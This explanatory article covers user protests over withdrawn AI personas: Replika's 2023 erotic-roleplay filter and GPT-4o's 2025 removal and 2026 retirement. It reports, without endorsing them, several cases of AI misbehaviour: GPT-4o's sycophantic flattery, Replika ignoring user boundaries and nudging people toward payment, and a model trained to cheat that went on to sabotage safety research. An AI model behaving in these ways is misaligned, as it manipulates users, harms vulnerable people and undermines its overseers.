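# User backlash to withdrawn AI personas: Replika in 2023 and GPT-4o in 2025

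## What an AI persona is and how one is withdrawn

An AI persona is the recognisable character a user meets in an AI system. It consists of the system's tone, its habits, what it remembers about the user, and what it will and will not do. Developers often alter personas and sometimes remove them. From here on, a withdrawal means a developer's removal of a persona, a behaviour or a whole model from people who had been using it. A reversal is the developer's decision to restore some or all of what it withdrew.

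Two withdrawals drew unusually strong protest. In February 2023 the companion app Replika removed erotic roleplay, then restored it for some users some weeks later. In August 2025 OpenAI removed the model GPT-4o from its chatbot ChatGPT, restored it within days, and retired it in February 2026. Many protesters had formed an attachment, an emotional bond in which a user seeks closeness, comfort or security from a particular persona. Some of them described the loss as grief.

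### Replika and ChatGPT

Replika is a chatbot app that the San Francisco company Luka released in November 2017. Its founder, Eugenia Kuyda, traces it to a chatbot she built from the text messages of a friend who died in 2015. According to eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, users choose a character's looks, hobbies and personality traits and then talk to it by text, voice message or call. Luka has marketed it as "The AI companion who cares". A relationship setting sets the tone of the chats. Replika's *How do I change my relationship status* lists the options as friend, romantic partner, sister or brother, and mentor, and all except friend require a paid subscription. In early 2023 the romantic setting cost $69.99 a year, according to *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* (2023), a Reuters story republished by the news site Kitco.

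Counts of Replika's users differ. The usual figure for January 2023 is 10 million, but in March the company claimed a total of 2 million, of whom 250,000 paid, according to the same Reuters story. In July, *Stigma of dating a chatbot will fade, Replika CEO predicts* (Kahn, 2023) reported 2 million active users and 500,000 subscribers. The 10 million figure probably includes everyone who had ever signed up.

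ChatGPT is a general-purpose assistant that OpenAI opened to the public in November 2022. People use it to write, program and look things up, and by spring 2025 it had about 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. GPT-4o, a model that handles text, images and sound, came out in May 2024 and was the default in ChatGPT until GPT-5 replaced it. OpenAI gave ChatGPT a default personality meant to be useful, supportive and respectful of different values, but did not design it as a companion and was slow to notice how many people confided in it. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that people had begun using ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice", which it had not seen as much even a year before. GPT-4o's character also changed during that time, as OpenAI had by then released five major updates to it, all aimed at personality and helpfulness.

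### What a persona is made of

The character that a user knows comes from several separate parts. The most basic is the model's weights, the stored numbers that make up a trained model, without which nobody can run it again. A developer sets these numbers in two stages. During pretraining, the model processes a huge amount of text, and the training procedure adjusts the weights until the model is good at predicting what comes next in a document. Predicting a novel or a forum quarrel well requires some ability to imitate the people in it. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* proposes that a pretrained model can therefore already simulate a great many characters, real and fictional. If a developer formats the input as a dialogue between a user and an assistant, the model will continue the assistant's part.

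Post-training, which includes what developers call fine-tuning, then narrows the range to one particular assistant. OpenAI says it first trains the model on ideal responses from people or existing models. It then has the model answer prompts, scores each answer on reward signals such as whether it is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it, and adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The choice of signals and how much each one counts shape the model's behaviour, so a developer that changes the balance gets a somewhat different character, even if it didn't intend to.

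It is hard to predict how much further training will change a persona. Anthropic reports that when its researchers trained its model Claude to cheat on coding tasks, the model also began to sabotage safety research and express a wish for world domination. The company's explanation is that the training strengthened a type of character, the sort of person who cheats, along with that character's other traits. If that is right, a developer cannot count on changing one habit without affecting the rest of the persona. Anthropic is confident that the theory captures an important part of how current assistants behave, but less confident that it is complete or will still hold as post-training grows longer and more intensive. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* links character traits to patterns of activity inside the network, but also calls shaping character "more of an art than a science".

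The remaining parts of a persona are outside the model's weights, and a developer can change them far more quickly. One is the system prompt, the hidden instructions that the developer places before every conversation. Another is memory. Replika keeps some memories in a tab where the user can read, add or delete them, and draws the rest from patterns across the whole conversation history. Replika says on its help pages that this makes the character more personal the longer someone uses it. Two people's Replikas are therefore different characters, even though the same model produces both. Memory can also worsen a model's faults. OpenAI saw cases in which it made GPT-4o more sycophantic (more prone to flatter and agree with users at the expense of truth or their interests), though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

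Replika also uses content filters. Its post *Creating a safe Replika experience* describes a classifier that sorts every message, from the user or the model, into one of five categories: safe, unsafe, romantic, insult or self-harm. During training, the company uses these categories to discard unsuitable candidate answers. During a live chat, the category and other factors, such as the relationship setting, help determine what kind of answer the user gets. When the classifier detects self-harm, the app retrieves a reply that staff have written or selected instead of generating one. Staff can also script answers on a topic that is causing controversy, which is much faster than retraining the model.

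Users see none of this directly. They only notice that their companion or assistant has changed from one day to the next. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o, for example, it moved existing conversations to newer models, as its article *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* explains. Users could still read all their past messages, but a different model wrote the next reply.

### Five kinds of withdrawal

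A persona has several parts, so a developer can withdraw it in several ways. These ways differ considerably in how much the user loses and in who can restore the persona.

A developer can filter out one behaviour while leaving the model in place. Replika's removal of erotic roleplay was nominally a withdrawal of this kind, since the app, name, avatar and memories stayed the same. The company can later lift a filter without retraining anything, and can do so for only some accounts. Users can't lift it themselves, but they may find wordings that get past it.

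*Replacing the default model.* The developer changes which model answers when someone opens the app. If the old model stays in a menu, users can undo the change themselves. This is legacy access, which means that an old model or behaviour remains available to some users after it stops being the default. In organisations, whoever runs the account may make the decision. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* describes a switch that lets these customers bring back selected older models for a limited period. Unlike in an ordinary upgrade, in August 2025 OpenAI changed the default and removed GPT-4o from the menu at the same time, so only OpenAI could reverse the change.

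*Routing some messages elsewhere.* In September 2025 OpenAI began testing a router, a program that selects a model for each message, for conversations on "sensitive and emotional topics". Someone who had chosen GPT-4o could get an answer from GPT-5 or a reasoning model instead. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that the switch was temporary and worked message by message, and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked. The Decoder noted that users had no obvious way to know without asking. They also could not turn the router off, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*. This is the shortest kind of withdrawal, since the old persona may return one message later, but it affects the very conversations in which an attached user is likely to care most about which persona is answering.

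*Ending access in the app.* On 13 February 2026, after two weeks' notice (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT but kept it in the API, the service through which developers call a model from their own software. Some business and education customers kept the model inside custom chatbots until 3 April. OpenAI could have restored GPT-4o to ChatGPT at any time, as it had in August 2025. A user with some technical skill could also use the API to rebuild something like the former persona from instructions and old notes.

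The likeness might be poor, however, because "GPT-4o" named a family of models. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* pointed out that the chat version, listed as chatgpt-4o-latest, was a text-only model distinct from the full GPT-4o. It left the API on 17 February, four days after the retirement in the app, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*. Developers could still use older dated versions after that, and OpenAI plans to shut down the last two general-purpose ones on 14 January 2027. Even then, the company may sell some developers dedicated capacity to keep running a model past its shutdown date, which would be impossible if a shutdown destroyed the weights.

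Deleting a model's weights is irreversible unless a copy survives elsewhere. Retraining with the same data and methods would probably produce only a close relative of the old model. Companies have little financial reason to delete weights. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic attributes the expense of old models to serving them, which costs more with every model it keeps available, and calls preserving the weights a low-cost step. It promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. *Where do old AI models go when they die?* (Caswell, 2026) concludes that retired models are almost never completely deleted. Some even remain available to users. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but continued to offer it to paying subscribers, according to the company's *An update on our model deprecation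 commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

All five depend on the developer running the model on its own servers, as Luka and OpenAI did. If a developer has published the weights for anyone to download, it can stop offering the model but cannot recall the copies.

### Why withdrawal has to be possible

Developers retire most models because keeping them running takes money and attention. They must also be able to withdraw a system for safety reasons, because some faults come to light only after release.

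GPT-4o itself was an example a few months before the protests. On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI rolled out an update that made the model much more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI acknowledged risks to mental health and of emotional over-reliance. Before the launch, automated evaluations had looked good, though none measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the new version had seemed to like it. Some expert testers had reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway, which it later called the wrong decision. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. That night engineers changed the system prompt to reduce the worst of the behaviour, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

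OpenAI concluded that its evaluations "won't catch everything". If so, a company must be able to withdraw a system quickly when testing misses a problem. OpenAI promises developers at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, but makes an exception when safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline. Critics of abrupt removals tend to grant the same exception. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* argued that users deserve several months to move from one model to another, except where there is a risk of catastrophic harm.

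The April rollback was an easy case, though, because people had used the faulty version for less than a week and the one they got back was familiar. A fault might instead turn up in a persona that users have confided in for a year or more, and they might like the persona partly because of that fault. OpenAI suspected that its own training data reflected this kind of preference. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) reports that active Replika users feel closer to their companion than to their best human friend, and expect to mourn its loss more than that of any other technology.

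The people a withdrawal is meant to protect may fight it hardest, and they are often paying customers. Luka and OpenAI both partly gave way after their users protested, which is some reason to think that attachment can make a withdrawal infeasible, meaning that a developer cannot carry it out and keep to it. But OpenAI did remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT six months later. Whether attachment prevents a withdrawal or only makes it slower and more painful depends on what happened in each case and why the companies changed course.

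## Replika in 2023: erotic roleplay removed, then restored for some

Luka considered removing erotic talk from Replika years before it did so. When the app launched in 2017, most of its replies were scripted or retrieved from a set of existing lines, and generative AI wrote only about a tenth. By early 2023 generative AI wrote about 90 percent, and users could lead it to any subject. Eugenia Kuyda, then Replika's chief executive, described the change in *Creating Compassionate AI with Replika's Eugenia Kuyda*, from the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, which interviewed her twice around the time of the dispute. She said that around 2018 some users began to take conversations well beyond flirting, and that the company's first reaction was to stop them. It relented after hearing from people who were disabled, recently bereaved or in failing relationships. If her account is right, users' stories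 had already persuaded Luka to keep erotic talk once, before it charged for the app.

### What Luka had been selling

Once Luka began to charge, the paid romantic setting included explicit chat and "spicy selfies", suggestive pictures of the avatar. A PC Gamer writer recalled in *A chatbot with roots in a dead artist's memorial* that in late 2022 he began seeing Replika ads on social media that promised "NSFW pics" (not safe for work) and "hot roleplay".

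How deliberate this was became a main point of dispute. Artem Rodichev, a former head of AI at Replika who had worked there for seven years, told Reuters that the company put more emphasis on sexual content once it saw that this could increase subscriptions. In the same story, Kuyda denied luring anyone with promises of sex. She said the company had briefly tried and advertised "hot selfies", which she did not consider sexual because the avatars were not fully naked. A company representative told PC Gamer that a single ad focused on romance had run for less than two weeks. The magazine thought this understated the number and reach of the ads, and users had saved a collection of them as proof. Whatever Kuyda had intended in 2017, someone who bought a year's subscription in January 2023 had good reason to think that it included erotic roleplay.

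Other users had never wanted erotic roleplay. AFP's *Sexting chatbot ban points to looming battle over AI rules* reported that by late 2022 people were complaining that the chatbot sent them unwanted explicit texts and images. A research team later searched about 35,000 negative reviews on Google's app store and found more than 800 that described harassment or other unwanted behaviour. According to Drexel University's *What Happens When a Companion Chatbot Crosses the Line?*, 22% of those reviewers said the chatbot persistently ignored boundaries they had set, and 11% felt it was trying to manipulate them into paying for a premium account. Luka therefore had a safety problem to solve, and some of its customers would have welcomed a filter.

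### The Italian order

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted on 2 February 2023, after press reports described tests of the app that pointed to risks for minors and emotionally vulnerable people. The authority had also examined the app and found that Replika asked new users only for a name, an email address and a gender. The app did not block people even when they said they were under age. The app stores rated Replika for ages 17 and up, but Luka's terms of service banned only children under 13 and let older minors in with a parent's permission.

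Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023) gives two further grounds. First, Replika promised to improve people's mood and calm their anxiety, which the authority thought could increase the risk to fragile users. Second, European law requires a company to have a valid basis for processing personal data, and the privacy policy did not make clear what Luka's was. A contract could not be the basis for processing children's data, because minors in Italy cannot enter into a contract of this kind.

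The Garante's president therefore ordered Luka to stop processing the data of users in Italy immediately and gave the company 20 days to report what it had done. Luka complied by blocking the app there. The order applied only to Italy and did not require Luka to remove erotic roleplay.

### The filter

In Vice's *'It's Hurting Like Hell'* (2023), users far from Italy reported that within days Replika had stopped responding to sexual advances. Many got a stock reply such as "let's change the subject". The change was inconsistent at first. When Vice tested the app one Tuesday, its Replika mostly deflected, but the next day the chatbot suggested a make-out session. The app had stopped sending "spicy selfies" altogether.

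The filter also caught a lot of conversation that wasn't sexual. One man who had had his Replika for more than three years wrote that he had to check every comment in case it triggered a scripted reply. Another user complained that the chatbot would still initiate intimate exchanges and then refuse to continue when he responded. This is what one would expect from a filter added to an unchanged model.

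Luka was also moving users to a larger language model at about this time, so some of them saw their chatbot's character change twice. One subscriber told the updated chatbot that she was his wife and showed it a screenshot as proof. It replied that they were not a couple and that its decision was final. These accounts come from *Replika your money or your wife* (giovanh, 2023), a furious blog post by someone who had never used the app but who quotes users and company statements at length. To many users, the chatbot seemed like a different character after the changes.

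Luka explained little of this in advance. In late January, when users asked whether it planned to restrict romance, Kuyda assured them that "we're not taking anything away", according to giovanh. In February, an account under her name posted on Reddit that Replika had new safety measures and filters, but did not describe them. Many users learned that erotic roleplay was finished from the administrator of a Facebook group, who claimed to have heard it from Luka. Kuyda did not write that the filters were "here to stay" until 12 February. She argued that the company could not keep users safe while giving them access to unfiltered models.

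Five days later, Kuyda told Vice that Replika's original purpose was friendship and that this had never changed. Motherboard, Vice's technology section, summarised her as saying that the app was never meant to be erotic. Users responded by pointing to the app's ads. Replika's early history supports her claim about its original purpose, but the claim is much less convincing as a description of the product people were buying in the winter of 2022–23.

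### Whether Italy caused the filter

Kuyda has consistently denied a link. She told Reuters the clean-up had nothing to do with the Italian ban or investors. The Decoder's *Replika's chatbot dilemma shows why people shouldn't trust companies with their feelings* reports that she also said the filter had been in the works long before the ruling. On The Cognitive Revolution, she said that "no one pressured us" and that Luka had accepted a small dip in revenue.

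Some of the evidence supports her. giovanh dates the first signs of filtering to January, and users' questions late that month show that rumours were already circulating. The harassment complaints, which Vice had reported on in January, gave Luka a separate reason to act. Luka also didn't need a worldwide filter to comply with an order about Italy, because it had already blocked Italian users.

But the timing suggests a connection, because most reports of changed companions came just after the Garante's announcement. The order also rested on a law that applies across the European Union, so regulators elsewhere could have followed, with fines that might have reached tens of millions of euros. On 31 March 2023, Luka asked the Garante to lift the block and listed steps it had taken, with specific reference to the order. It said it had closed sexual conversations to new users as one of these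 steps, according to Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025). This is weaker evidence of a connection than it looks, since a company asking a regulator to lift a ban has reason to mention anything that might help.

Luka had probably decided to restrict sexual content before February. The order probably made it act faster and more bluntly, though the evidence for this is weaker. Rushing out a filter under legal pressure would explain the bugs and the poor communication, but so would carelessness.

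### What users said and did

Moderators of the Replika forum on Reddit posted a list of resources for struggling people, including links to suicide hotlines, and kept it pinned for more than a week. "It's like losing a best friend," one user told Vice. Travis Butterworth, a leatherworker in Denver who had designated his Replika, Lily Rose, as his wife, called her "a shell of her former self". He told Reuters that the isolation was the worst part, because he did not know how to tell anyone around him that he was grieving. Another user, Richard, said that losing his Replika had sent him into a depression "to the point of suicidal ideation". He also doubted that Replika had ever been a safe product and called it highly addictive.

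These accounts come from people who chose to speak, and reporters sought out those most affected. They show that some users suffered badly, but not how many. Later studies that measured the change in forum posts are a better guide to the number.

Even users who had paid for erotic roleplay lost more than sex when it was removed. A Norwegian woman in her fifties, quoted by Longreads, said her chatbot Max had helped her manage lifelong social anxiety, depression and panic attacks. Several users said the rejection hurt most. They had come to Replika to be accepted without judgment, and now they were being turned away in corporate policy language. One man wrote that Luka would have done less damage by shutting down the app.

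Users also left one-star reviews, which pulled the app's rating on Google Play down to 3.3 in the PC Gamer writer's region and reportedly to 2.6 in Sweden. Some demanded refunds, and a few got them. Others looked for rival apps or tried wordings that might get past the filter. An open letter to Kuyda asked for an opt-in switch for intimacy, pointing out that Luka was already planning to let users choose between language models.

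Luka must have expected some outcry. Kuyda told The Cognitive Revolution that the company had once removed the option to choose a Replika's profile picture, and that people had been almost as vocal about that. She knew from experience that users became extremely upset when they lost something they were attached to. Luka went ahead anyway, and in mid-February it still insisted that it would not back down.

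### The partial reversal

On 24 March 2023, about seven weeks after the filter appeared, Kuyda announced on Facebook and Reddit that anyone who had signed up before 1 February 2023 could switch back to the earlier version of the chatbot. Some later accounts place the reversal in May, but a Reuters story published by Inquirer Technology, *AI chatbot company Replika restores erotic roleplay for some users* (2023), is dated 26 March. Luka's 31 March letter to the Garante also describes the new arrangement as already in force.

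In her post, Kuyda conceded the users' main point, that after the February update "your Replika changed, its personality was gone". She wrote that the only remedy was to give people their partners back exactly as they had been. Butterworth switched the old Lily Rose back on and found her "enthusiastic", but then began to worry that the developers would forget her now that she ran on an obsolete version. Luka was indeed putting its effort into newer models, but as late as August 2025, Replika still kept a model from around 2020 for users who refused to move, according to TBPN Digest's *Replika's Eugenia Kuyda on the GPT-4o deprecation backlash* (2025).

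Luka did not restore erotic roleplay for people who had joined on or after 1 February. Kuyda said the company would instead work with psychologists and relationship experts on a separate app for romance, which it released that year as Blush. Italian users did not regain erotic roleplay either, because Replika was still blocked in Italy. When Luka negotiated the app's return there in June, it offered a free version and a paid one with romantic but no sexual content.

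Luka described the concession carefully, calling the option "version history". Kuyda said that Replika would continue not to support erotic content, according to a news report reposted by Mission Everywhere (2023). A week after telling users that they could have their partners back, Luka told the Garante that it had restricted sexual conversations to existing users. Both statements were accurate. The cut-off date let the company appease angry users while keeping the policy for later customers, who had not lost a persona.

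### How many users it concerned

Luka's figures on romance and sex look contradictory. Its representatives later said that explicit chats made up only 5% of conversations at the time of the decision, a figure the press reported in October 2023. Yet 60% of paying users reportedly had a romantic relationship with their Replika. The 60% figure is harder to date, but it is consistent with Kuyda's statement, which giovanh cited in March 2023, that most subscribers had such a relationship. She said about 40% of all users, free and paying, wanted a romantic partner.

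The 5% figure is a share of conversations, while the 60% figure is a share of paying users. Most conversation in a romantic relationship is also not explicit. The company's totals from March 2023 show how both figures can be true. Of its 2 million users, 250,000 paid, and 60% of those is 150,000 people, or 7.5% of all users. If these 150,000 each held four times as many conversations as other users did, they would account for about a quarter of all conversations. If one in five of theirs was explicit, and nobody else's was, explicit chats would make up about 5% of the total. The fourfold and one-in-five figures are hypothetical but plausible.

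So Luka could truthfully call erotic roleplay a small part of activity on Replika, even though it mattered to a large share of paying users. The 5% figure also understates how many people the filter affected, because the filter interrupted ordinary affection too.

The day after the reversal, Kuyda said that a "low single-digit percent" of eligible users had gone back to the old version, Inquirer Technology reported. Two percent of 2 million would be 40,000 people. The low percentage may not mean that few people cared, because users had had less than a day to hear about the change, and the eligible group presumably included many who had stopped using the app or had only ever wanted a friend.

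### The fine and the present policy

The Italian case went on for two more years. In June 2023 the Garante agreed to suspend the block if Luka improved its privacy policy and introduced age checks, including a cooling-off period to stop a rejected minor from immediately entering a different birth date. It continued to investigate the app as it was on the day of the original order. Luka argued that it had an establishment in the Netherlands, which would have put the Dutch authority in charge, but it offered no proof. Luka did not reply when the Garante notified it of the formal charges in February 2024.

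The Garante fined Luka 5 million euros in a decision dated 10 April 2025 and made public on 19 May. According to its press release, *AI*, as of 2 February 2023 Luka had not identified a legal basis for its use of personal data, its privacy policy was inadequate and it had no mechanism for checking ages. The age checks it had added since then were still deficient. The Garante also opened a separate inquiry into how Luka had trained its model. An appeal against the decision was still pending in May 2026. The fine concerned data protection and children, not the distress that the filter caused adult users.

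Erotic roleplay seems to have returned for more than the early customers. In May 2023, Luka told the Garante that it had disabled explicit content for new users. A more recent guide to the app from the phone company Vodafone describes a romantic partner setting that allows roleplay with adult themes, and filters that block adult content in the free version. It mentions no cut-off date for accounts. If the guide is right, Replika again offers paying adults roughly what it sold before February 2023.

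## GPT-4o: removed and restored in August 2025, retired in February 2026

OpenAI withdrew all or part of GPT-4o four times in under ten months. In April 2025 it withdrew a faulty update, and in August it removed the whole model. In September it stopped GPT-4o from answering in some emotional conversations, and in February 2026 it removed the model again. It gave way to protest only in August, when it restored the model to paying users only.

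### The April rollback

Users objected to the April update, and there is little sign that anyone opposed its rollback. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user complained that the model called people brilliant, visionary and sometimes divine. "That's not refinement. That's manipulation," the user wrote, and asked when OpenAI would explain how the model changed from day to day.

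Many people probably did not know that the flattering version was new, because OpenAI had expected the change to be subtle and had not announced it. Nobody had time to grow attached to it, so the episode is weak evidence of how attached users react when they lose a persona.

In its May account of the failure, OpenAI promised to treat personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch and to tell users about changes to ChatGPT's models, including subtle ones. The company wrote that it was learning to value consistent behaviour because so many people now depended on its models in daily life. Three months later, it removed GPT-4o, the most familiar of those models, on the day it launched the replacement.

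Some users already feared losing GPT-4o. The Change.org petition "Please Keep GPT-4o Available on ChatGPT" began collecting signatures in April 2025, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. Its organisers wanted GPT-4o to remain an option in ChatGPT and the API.

### 7 August: GPT-5 replaces the menu

On Thursday 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and retired eight older models from ChatGPT, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.5 and the reasoning model o3. According to the release notes, which the programmer Willison (2025) quoted the next day in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, ChatGPT would reopen old conversations in the closest GPT-5 equivalent. The older models disappeared from each account as soon as it received GPT-5. Developers could still use them through the API.

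One aim of GPT-5 was to get rid of the model menu, a list of similar names that few people understood. Many users had stayed with the default and so, as Willison pointed out, had missed a year of progress. GPT-5 came with an automatic switcher that selected a version of the model based on the prompt. If the switcher worked, most people would no longer need a menu.

OpenAI also had a safety reason to want people off GPT-4o. Shortly before the launch, it had admitted in a post that the model sometimes "fell short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency". It was also preparing to change how ChatGPT handled serious personal decisions, so that someone who asked whether to leave a partner would get help thinking it through instead of a verdict. Casey Fiesler, a professor whose comments Willison reported, thought ChatGPT should be more careful with such questions, but that a person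 who already relied on it for life advice could suffer a sudden loss when it changed.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later gave a simpler explanation for the abrupt change. According to Platformer's *My dinner with Altman*, he told reporters at a dinner that the company had assumed almost everyone would be happy to get an upgraded model and had not considered the relationships some people had formed with the old one. This is consistent with how OpenAI switched everyone in the middle of their conversations, which it probably would not have done if it had expected distress.

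GPT-5's switcher was also down for part of Thursday, the model's first day, and Altman wrote that GPT-5 "seemed way dumber" as a result. Many people therefore compared a GPT-4o they knew well with a GPT-5 that was not working properly.

### 8 to 12 August: the reversal

On Friday Altman and several colleagues answered questions about GPT-5 on Reddit. The most frequent topic was GPT-4o, according to TechRadar's *'We hear you'*. "GPT-5 is wearing the skin of my dead friend," one user wrote. Altman called the image evocative and replied that OpenAI was working on something. Another user asked him to keep both GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, saying each had its own personality and creative rhythm.

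Around noon in California, Altman wrote that OpenAI would bring GPT-4o back for subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the $20-a-month plan, and would "watch usage to determine how long to support it". OpenAI had given in after about a day, whereas Luka had taken seven weeks to do so with Replika.

Over the weekend Altman made further concessions, including a limit of 3,000 messages a week for GPT-5's reasoning mode. In an 11 August post he wrote that people's attachment to particular AI models felt "different and stronger" than to earlier technology. He added that removing models suddenly had been a mistake because users depended on them in their workflows. He was more guarded about emotional use. TechRadar's *Sam Altman is ‘uneasy’ about the way people use ChatGPT* quotes him as saying that most users could tell reality from fiction or role-play, but "a small percentage cannot", and that OpenAI did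 not want its AI to reinforce delusions in fragile people.

At first, subscribers had to turn on a setting for legacy models to find GPT-4o. On 12 August, OpenAI put it back in the menu by default for all paying users, from Plus customers to companies and universities, as VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* reported. Another setting brought back o3 and GPT-4.1. GPT-4.5 returned only for the $200-a-month Pro plan because it was expensive to run. Altman promised to give GPT-5 a warmer tone that would be less divisive than GPT-4o's. He also promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever retired GPT-4o.

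People on the free plan never regained access to GPT-4o after OpenAI withdrew it on 7 August, though later accounts usually say that users forced the company to restore the model.

Lost revenue may have played some part in the decision to restore GPT-4o. *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) links the reversal to cancellations, but it is unclear how many people cancelled. OpenAI's business as a whole was not in trouble, since API revenue roughly doubled in the 48 hours after the launch, according to Altman. Restoring the model was also easy, because OpenAI was still running it for developers and mainly had to offer it in the app again and find the computing capacity.

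By the Thursday after the launch, Altman was telling reporters that OpenAI had "definitely screwed some things up in the rollout". He said that only "a very small percentage" of users had intense relationships with a model. Asked whether he had felt any grief over GPT-4o, he said he "had not an ounce of that". Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was struck by how divided users were. He said in an interview, quoted in Futurism's *What Obsession?*, that some loved GPT-4o while others felt just as strongly that GPT-5 was better.

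### What people were complaining about

Attachment accounted for only part of the August protest. MacRumors' *ChatGPT Plus Users Can Keep Using GPT-4o After Complaints About GPT-5* (2025) lists complaints that GPT-5 lacked GPT-4o's personality, failed at tasks the older models had managed and gave replies that were too short, and that users reached their usage limits too quickly. People also resented the lack of warning. Platformer reported that some people who used ChatGPT for work suspected the switcher was sending their questions to cheaper, weaker models.

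OpenAI dealt with several of these complaints through changes that did not involve GPT-4o. Altman's list of changes from 8 August, reproduced in Willison (2025), included doubling GPT-5's usage limits for Plus subscribers, adjusting how the switcher chose between models and showing people which model had answered. OpenAI also restored GPT-4o, which suggests that limits and quality were not the whole problem.

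The return of GPT-4o also met demands for choice and warmth, and it is hard to say how much each mattered. Some subscribers wanted all the withdrawn models back on principle, or had built a routine on o3 that no longer worked. But people in the Reddit session asked for GPT-4o by name more than for anything else, and OpenAI restored it before the others. In January 2026, OpenAI said that some Plus and Pro users had needed more time to move some work, such as coming up with creative ideas, to another model, and that they had preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth.

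Often the same person had both reasons. Willison thought one Reddit user had captured something important. The user relied on GPT-4o for "creative collaboration, emotional nuance, roleplay" and long conversations full of context, and GPT-5 felt so different in these areas that it affected their ability to work. When someone writes fiction with a model, its warmth affects how well it does the job.

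The size of the protest is a poor guide to the number of users who were attached to GPT-4o. In a Reddit post that received 10,000 upvotes, one user accused OpenAI of the biggest bait-and-switch in AI history, then wrote that GPT-4o "wasn't just a tool for me" and had helped with anxiety, depression and some very dark periods. Some of the people who upvoted the post may have felt the same way about GPT-4o, while others may only have been angry that a product they paid for had changed overnight.

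### September: another model answers

OpenAI restored GPT-4o in August, but on 2 September it announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would begin sending sensitive conversations to its reasoning models instead. The Decoder noted that the post described this as a safeguard for moments of "acute distress".

Late that month, people who had selected GPT-4o noticed that some answers did not sound like it. Users traced some of these to a variant named "gpt-5-chat-safety". Turley then confirmed that OpenAI was testing its router on all sensitive or emotional topics, not just acute distress. A user who was only talking about a bad day, or about affection for the chatbot, might now get a reply from a different model.

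Many of the objections were about honesty and control. One user quoted by TechRadar wrote that "adults deserve to choose the model that fits their workflow, context, and risk tolerance," and complained of "silent overrides" and a model menu that had become theatre. Supporters of GPT-4o started another petition, asking OpenAI to stop passing off other models as the one they had chosen. Their complaint about disclosure was fair, because the app did not tell users when it switched models.

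The protesters got only Turley's explanation, and the routing continued. OpenAI had restored GPT-4o under protest only weeks earlier, but it did not lift this narrower restriction, which mainly affected emotional conversations. The smaller scope probably helped OpenAI resist the pressure, since novelists and office workers could still use GPT-4o for nearly everything and fewer people had a reason to complain.

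OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025) reported that the company had consulted more than 170 mental health experts and taught ChatGPT's newer default model to recognise distress, calm a conversation down and direct people to professional help. By OpenAI's own measure, the update cut the responses that fell short of its standards by 65% to 80%. These improvements made it harder for OpenAI to justify leaving vulnerable people with GPT-4o.

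### The lawsuits

Some users campaigned to keep GPT-4o, but the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025 over what they said the model had done. *Friend or Tool?*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes their central allegation, that ChatGPT was "functioning exactly as designed" when it encouraged and validated whatever Raine expressed, including his most self-destructive thoughts. At the end of September OpenAI introduced parental controls and new procedures for conversations about self-harm.

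In November plaintiffs filed seven more lawsuits together, alleging that GPT-4o had manipulated users' emotions over long conversations. Lawyers and support groups have also claimed that the model put engagement ahead of safety, and have compared it to social media that draws people into ever more disturbing material. These are allegations, and OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o sometimes missed signs of delusion or dependence does not establish that the model caused a death. Several wrongful death suits that mention the model were still open in February 2026, according to Small (2026).

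Evidence from outside the courts is suggestive but hard to interpret. The Decoder reported that the Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by chatbots, had compiled roughly 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions by early 2026, most of them involving GPT-4o. But GPT-4o was the default in the most popular chatbot for more than a year, so it would probably account for most of the cases even if it were no more dangerous than its rivals. Showing that it was more dangerous would require comparing cases per user across models.

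The lawsuits still changed OpenAI's position. Loyal users praised GPT-4o for engaging with their emotions and taking their side, and the plaintiffs blamed a similar trait. As long as OpenAI kept offering GPT-4o, it risked another lawsuit over a model it had already criticised in public.

### The second removal

In November 2025 OpenAI told developers that it would remove the chat version of GPT-4o from the API the following February. A spokesperson told VentureBeat that this applied only to the API and that the company had not announced a schedule for removing the model from ChatGPT. Ten weeks later, on 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, along with GPT-4.1, o4-mini and the original GPT-5.

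OpenAI gave two main reasons for retiring GPT-4o. It had used the feedback from August to improve the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and users could now choose a base style such as "Friendly" and adjust the model's warmth and enthusiasm. Most usage had also moved to GPT-5.2, and OpenAI said only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. The company said retiring older models would let it focus on the ones most people used, and it acknowledged that some users would find the loss frustrating.

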